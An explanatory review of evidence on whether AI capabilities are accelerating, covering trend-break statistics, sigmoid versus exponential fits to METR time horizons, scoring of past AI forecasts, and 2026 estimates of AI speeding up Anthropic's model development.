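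Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When progress suddenly doubled in speed and the scores had a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where progress was steady, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration is as likely as not to begin with, and the method never misses a real one, a reported acceleration raises the probability to only 72%. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study. The break of April 2024 fell narrowly short of their own threshold, which required a doubling.

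The rate before the break is less certain than the rate after it, because Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Google's GLaM, the record holder in December 2021, scored 109 points, with a range from 89 to 116. The rise from 109 to GPT-4 Turbo's 127 in April 2024 works out to about 8 points a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure. If GLaM's true score was 116, the rate was about 5 points a year, and the acceleration was larger than 90%. If it was 89, the rate was about 16, and there was no acceleration.

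Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that real accelerations may be gradual, whereas the method looks for one sudden change.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), avoided some of these problems by using data almost entirely from 2023 onward. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This counters the advantage that flexible curves have when judged on the data used to fit them.

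Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Overall, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning training gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers could not determine the exact shape of the growth.

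The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three independent measures.

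### Whether reasoning models caused the acceleration

Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend in METR's data to February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview, and says that several models without reasoning training are on that trend.

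The ECI scores support this objection. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained an average of 6 points a year, against 14 for reasoning models, but the 6-point average combines two very different years. The best models without reasoning training gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 over the next 12 months, up to GPT-4.5. They had therefore sped up too, and by 2024 they were improving almost as fast as reasoning models did later.

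Reasoning training explains the sudden rise in late 2024 better than it explains the change in the rate of progress. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together raised the record by almost 13 points in six months. Part of the measured acceleration was also a recovery from the unusually flat year after GPT-4, since a break in the trend is easy to find where a long pause ends.

### The rate since GPT-5

The record on the index kept rising after GPT-5's release in August 2025, which is evidence against a plateau starting with that model. It reached 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The gain over those ten months was more than half the gain over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September.

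The record score on the index rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Astra. The index therefore shows neither a plateau nor a further acceleration since reasoning models appeared, but the scores are too uncertain to rule out a moderate change. Claude Fable 5's 90% range of 159 to 166 corresponds to a rise of 11 to 19 points a year since GPT-5.

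New data can also change old scores. Llama 3-70B, a Meta model from April 2024, scored 119.1 in the earlier edition of the index and 122.6 in the later one. In July 2026 Epoch AI began tracking another 13 benchmarks, and seven of the latest additions count towards the index, according to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Harder tests keep the index from saturating, but each addition slightly changes what it measures.

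### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

The most direct statistical case for a coming plateau used METR's time horizons. In their original study, Kwa and colleagues had fitted a sigmoid, but its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

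They also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is the ability of the base model, and R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. B and R each follow a sigmoid over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their size. The two parts multiply because reasoning needs a good base model and makes it much more useful. The fit put the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

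The typical gap between the curve and the measured horizons was 5 minutes for the single sigmoid, 14 minutes for the two-part sigmoid and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. These figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.

The comparison's design favours the sigmoids. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the newest models, with horizons of two hours or more, count for far more than GPT-4, whose horizon was a few minutes. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The sigmoids also have more adjustable constants, and the test used the same data as the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

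### Why early data fit both curves

A short calculation shows why the two sides could disagree about the same 15 models. Far below its ceiling K, a sigmoid S is almost identical to an exponential E. As it rises, the ratio between them is:

S / E = 1 − S / K

At a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is therefore 10% below the exponential, which makes the exponential 11% higher. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. The sigmoid's doubling time lengthens by the same factors, as the table shows for a curve that starts out doubling every seven months.

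| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by sigmoid | Current doubling time of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 1.11 | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 1.33 | 9.3 months |
| 50% | 2 | 14 months |
| 75% | 4 | 28 months |
| 90% | 10 | 70 months |

Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 22 months on this curve. In that time, the gap between the curve and an exponential, which forecasters would have to notice, grows from 11% to a factor of two. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, so a single measurement that imprecise could not reveal a twofold difference. Combining results from several models is more precise, but only if their errors are independent.

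The problem is harder in practice because nobody knows the true exponential in advance. An exponential fitted to data from a sigmoid grows slightly more slowly than the true one, which hides part of the gap. The ceiling is also almost impossible to estimate from early data. At 1% of the ceiling, a sigmoid with a ceiling ten times higher would differ from the real one by less than 1%.

A lengthening doubling time is the clearest early sign of a ceiling. The doubling time should reach twice its initial length by the inflection point.

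### What METR measured next

The sigmoid fit implies a ceiling that can be tested against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit placed in early June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A sigmoid that fits the data closely must have been below that in early June, so its ceiling would be at most about four and a half hours.

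Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, had a horizon of 289 minutes. That was already slightly above the ceiling, although METR's later correction of up to 20% could bring it back below. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, and even the low end of its range was 5 hours. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts METR's figure for April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. By September, the best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours.

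The two-part curve fit the data only a little longer. At METR's original pace, the horizon would have been 5 to 7 hours in July 2026, when the curve was expected to start levelling off. Reasoning would have been just past half its ceiling and base ability well past half, so the horizon could only roughly double again, to between 10 and 14 hours. Models had probably passed that range by the spring.

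The doubling time also shortened from seven months to about three and a half, whereas near the ceiling of a sigmoid it would lengthen. METR's original exponential forecast was also too slow. A sigmoid with a much higher ceiling would still fit all the data.

One assumption in the two-part curve looks wrong in hindsight. Ge and colleagues argued that base ability had levelled off because further scaling cost too much. In early 2026, however, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. A method that has stopped producing gains can produce them again if developers invest more in it or solve the problem that held it back.

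### When successive S-curves add up to steady growth

Individual technologies usually level off, but a series of them can keep overall progress going. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten over two years, then stops helping just as the next method takes over. The horizon would double about every seven months. Over a decade, this series of S-curves would look like a single exponential.

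For this to work, the gains must multiply and new methods must keep arriving on time. If the next method came two years late, the horizon would not grow for those two years, and its average doubling time over the four-year cycle would be 14 months. If each method added the same number of hours, the horizon would grow linearly, and keeping growth exponential would require each new method to add more hours than the last.

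Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed number of technologies whose gains multiply. The total rises exponentially while all of them are growing. Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls, and when the last one does, progress stops. With four equal technologies, the doubling time would be a third longer than the original after the first levelled off, twice as long after the second, and four times as long after the third. Fixing the number of technologies in advance therefore guarantees that the forecast ends in a plateau. Ge and colleagues say their prediction holds only if there is no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

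METR's exponential depends on the opposite assumption, that breakthroughs will continue at about the past rate. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. But the record is short, and the two largest so far, scaling up pretraining and training models to reason, are too few to show how often to expect another.

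## Early 2026: how earlier forecasts compared with results

Later models exceeded both METR's original exponential forecast and the sigmoids that critics fitted to its data. By early 2026, several larger sets of forecasts could also be checked against results. Most of these forecasts were too low on benchmark scores, although those in the best-known scenario of very rapid progress were too high.

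Forecasters mostly use one of three methods. Some extend a trend in past results, and some pool many people's judgements, usually by taking the median. Others model the inputs to AI progress, such as spending and compute, and estimate what they will produce.

### A model of inputs with one bad number

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a well-known model of the inputs to AI development, which she used to estimate when a developer could afford to train an AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

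Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243, so this one input made her estimate of effective compute about 65 times too low. She had relied mainly on a study of a single image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the easy gains. She had said she was less certain of this input than of the others.

### Extending a trend to January 2026

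*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast benchmark scores in two steps. The leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, had risen in a nearly straight line, and the researchers extended that line to future release dates. They then fitted an S-curve to estimate the benchmark score for each rating.

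To choose a method, they fitted six methods to older models and checked how well each predicted newer ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. A similar method based on models' results across many benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores.

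Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort people put into getting good results from a finished model. For the low forecast, they ran 17 models in a simple program with a few basic tools. For the high one, they added the best publicly reported results. The difference was already large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 62% with the best public one.

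### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the pooled forecasts from a survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores that anyone would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

Most respondents heard about the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI, which later helped score the forecasts, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group far more bullish about AI than the public.

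The table gives the survey's median forecasts, the low and high forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026, and the best results at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Survey median | Trend forecast, low and high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
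| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 (low only) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 54% and 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 55% and 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The crowd and the extended trend gave almost the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, where both were a little too high, and for Cybench, where both were far too low. On RE-Bench, the crowd was much closer than the trend. That comparison is unfair to the trend, because the result is the best score anyone had reported, while Pimpale and colleagues had only low-elicitation data. They had also warned that reasoning models, which were rare in their data, could make their forecasts too low. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August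 2025 to May 2033. The best model passed 1 in 2025, although that result covers only five of the seven RE-Bench problems.

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3's 24% score on the benchmark while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those given after it was about 10 points too high. The result of 40.7% is also doubtful, because Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

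Faulty problems may also explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecasts. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 suggested a maximum score of about 84%, below both the survey median and the high trend forecast. Epoch AI had doubted that faults were holding scores near 80%, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had together solved 87% of the problems. However, models could have solved some of those problems using memorised answers.

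### Why the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, so 20 points correspond to eight tasks. Epoch AI identifies two likely reasons for the error, based on explanations from only a few dozen respondents. Some argued that the tasks were hard, and they did not project the existing trend forward. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks would bring more scrutiny.

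The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point. It listed 35% as the best score, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for o1. An increase from 35% to 62% is about 1.1 logits. Adding 1.1 logits to 45% gives 71%, so the outdated figure could explain about nine points of the 20-point shortfall.

Respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 86% to 87% of these ranges on three of the five benchmarks, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

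### Revenue, risk and public concern

The forecasts for AI's effects outside benchmarks were less accurate. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Here too, the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion.

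The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but actual growth was about 4.8-fold. Applying the forecast growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the result.

However, forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

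Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Many respondents had argued correctly that models would struggle to invent new threats, but they underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training. Epoch AI's judgment is open to dispute because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved.

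### The 2022 tournament

A smaller group had made similar forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Just under half were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier contests, and the rest were experts. They worked in teams for four months and earned rewards for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 have now reached their resolution dates.

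The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what happened in AI. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

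The experts did better on all four, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Rapid improvement in language models was behind all four results, so they are not independent. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement was likely to give forecasts that were too low on all four.

The participants expected too much of climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all questions that had come due, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

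Individual participants did no better than a simple program that extended current trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not clearly beat the program. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple methods.

### The expert panel

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

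The score is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment on the article. At the time of the survey, the top four models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems that no earlier model had solved. The experts' forecast of 14% was clearly too low, but it differed from the actual 33% by about three problems.

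Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

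An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That rate matches METR's original estimate from March 2025, but horizons had been growing faster than that for at least a year. METR's November tests also suggest that the forecast for the end of 2026 was too low. For the models discussed earlier, the 50% horizon was 4 to 11 times as long as the 80% horizon. If the same is true of models with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon is between 3.7 and 10 hours.

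The panel's forecasts for later years imply a much slower pace. The median expert gave even odds that an 80% horizon of eight hours would arrive by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. The horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, so even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

### AI 2027, a forecast that ran ahead

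The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, made the opposite error in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were similar to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. He also said that specific claims give people something definite to examine but are less likely to be true than vague ones.

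In early 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025. For each measure, they divided the actual speed of progress by the speed in their scenario, so 50% would mean that progress was half as fast as predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives an overall figure of about 65%. If events continued at that rate, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. The forecasters expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

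The result depended considerably on how they combined the measures. There were only 15 numerical predictions, and seven were about compute. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. They preferred to average within each category first so that compute would not dominate, which produced the lower figure.

The forecasters found most of their scenario's descriptive predictions on track. As the scenario had suggested, coding agents became useful at work, while general personal assistants struggled to find users. However, the forecasters had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the actual lead was about zero to two months.

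By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its central figure. Some of the increase may come from changes in method, because the project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the new calculation. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI that can replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The project's biggest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as respondents to the AI Digest survey also did. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

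### Mathematics and party planning

Cotra, who had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, made a new set of forecasts in January 2026. By early March, some of these also looked too low, including her forecast of the 50% time horizon on software tasks.

She had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and had given AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. She checked all ten forecasts in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), using two AI models for much of the research.

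Progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts. Several AI systems completed the easier task by getting perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The harder task was to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers, so Cotra considered her forecast beaten only "in spirit". Models had also completed the easier game-playing task by finishing a Pokémon game.

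AI improved more slowly at practical organisation. Cotra could not find a clear case of AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, even though it seemed able to do each part. The harder task, planning a wedding for 100 guests, was still far off, and she expected poor reliability and judgment to cause serious problems there. Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

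### Recurring errors and a small sample

The AI Digest survey, the 2022 tournament and the LiveCodeBench question provide ten AI test results that can be compared with forecasts. The forecasts were clearly too low on seven, about right on two and too high on one. Seven out of ten is not strong evidence of a general bias, especially since the same few companies' models produced all the results. The AI 2027 grades show that people who expect very rapid change can overestimate progress.

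There is even less evidence on other subjects. The survey had one revenue question, and the median answer was about half the true figure. Leopold Aschenbrenner had sketched revenue of about $100 billion a year, and a forum post that scored his *Situational Awareness* after two years found actual revenue well behind this. The direction of the error on revenue therefore depended on the forecaster. Two sets of forecasts overestimated public concern, but each relied on one opinion-poll measure. On adoption, *AI 2027* was broadly right that personal assistants would be slow to catch on, while the lack of an AI-planned birthday party is only one example.

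### Distant dates that moved both ways

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but we can compare forecasts made at different times. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to participants quoted in Rose Hadshar's account of the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts. ChatGPT came out after the 2022 survey, and in the 2023 survey the median was 2047, a shift of 12 years compared with two between 2016 and 2022.

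In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the stronger one. The forecast for the stronger form had moved about eight years earlier, while the forecast for the weak form was still in the same year.

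The wording of a question and the choice of people to ask can affect a forecast as much as new evidence does. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2060, and experts 2046, for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test (imitating a person in conversation), answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an Atari game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030.

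In 2026, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that agreement an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%. A straight line between the panel's dates for higher probabilities gives even odds in about 2057. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an earlier error with another question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own verdict. The institute revised its report after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the error.

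The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised tasks and results from newer models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows the same reversal among other forecasters. It notes that a consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next change, because any change they expect should already be in today's forecast.

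Each of the group's newer forecasts extends the trend in one of three measures: time horizons, revenue or how much AI speeds up programming. For the simplest forecast based on programming speed, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that programmers would become dispensable at 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so programmers would become dispensable around May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months instead, this would happen in late 2027.

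All three measures led to similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. Lifland adds time to the model's forecast because the model may contain mistakes. In the group's earlier work, the model's forecast for a similar milestone was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

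## 2026: whether AI is speeding up its own development

By 2026 AI companies were developing the next generation of models by using their current ones to write code, set up experiments and analyse results. If this makes research faster, better models arrive sooner and can speed up research further. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help.

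For most of the year, the only figures on how much AI was speeding up its own development came from the AI companies. In November METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Later that month Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI could reliably do only short tasks in real research.

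### How the loop could speed up or stall

Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits the loop in which AI speeds up its own development into three stages. Better models add research labour, the kind of work that researchers and engineers do. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on how much compute a company has for experiments. More effort then produces better models.

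Some invented numbers show how the stages combine. Suppose a gain of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a company four times as much research labour, while its compute stays the same. If labour and compute matter equally, research effort per month is proportional to the square root of their product, so it doubles. Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. If the next 10 points need 1.5 times as much total effort as the last 10, they take 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the last 10 did.

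More generally, each gain takes k/m^w times as long as the one before. Here m is the factor by which labour grows with each gain, w is the weight of labour in total effort (between 0 and 1), and k is the factor by which the required effort grows. Progress accelerates if k/m^w is below 1. The table uses m = 4 and k = 1.5, and assumes that the first gain takes a year.

| Weight of labour | First 10 points | Second | Third | Fourth |
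|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 12.7 months | 13.5 months | 14.3 months |
| AI adds no labour | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

AI adds as much labour in the second row as in the first, but progress slows slightly because experiments depend more on scarce compute. AI is still very useful in that row, since the fourth gain would take more than three years without it. In the first row, all future gains together would take only 48 months, so some other limit would have to apply. Real companies also buy more compute and hire more people every year, which shortens the times in every row.

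A faster pace therefore does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. If AI tools doubled the speed of research once, a company would make twice as much progress each year, but that rate would then stay the same. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic measures its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. Its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) improved by about 13.6 points a year. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calculated to be 5.8 points above that trend. At the old rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

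The jump alone did not establish a new rate of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Mythos models belong to a larger family than Opus models, so size could explain the difference. If AI had made all of Anthropic's research much faster, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the benefit takes longer to reach a finished model. A single jump of 5.8 points, added to a year's usual 13.6, would also make that year's progress look 1.4 times as fast without changing the rate in later years.

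Estimates of how much AI was helping engineers were modest at the time. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from just before the announcement, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on the pace of new models would have been smaller.

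In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looked for signs of a change outside the benchmarks. He found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

However, total revenue can start growing faster even if no company does. Todd observed that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts the year with a fifth of it and 6.75-fold when Anthropic starts with half. Todd therefore thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep growing nearly tenfold once it had most of the revenue, which would speed up growth for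 the industry as a whole.

### Just under two

The most important threshold for Anthropic was AI doubling the company's pace of progress. In the public version of an August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration factor was slightly below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

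The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

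Anthropic's later figures were also below two. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. The first figure is a lower bound and the second is an estimate, so they don't form a time series.

Outsiders had few ways to check them. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days, partly to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. One task was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such tests help show what one model can do, but the company's pace also depends on its staff, its computers and the models it has not released.

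### What METR could examine

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

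Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and data on code and spending on AI agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

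### The estimate of 1.9

METR found that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Drawing on all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

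The confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the way the index converts benchmark results into points. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

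The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards, but that explanation no longer works once the new internal models are included. Their scores raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

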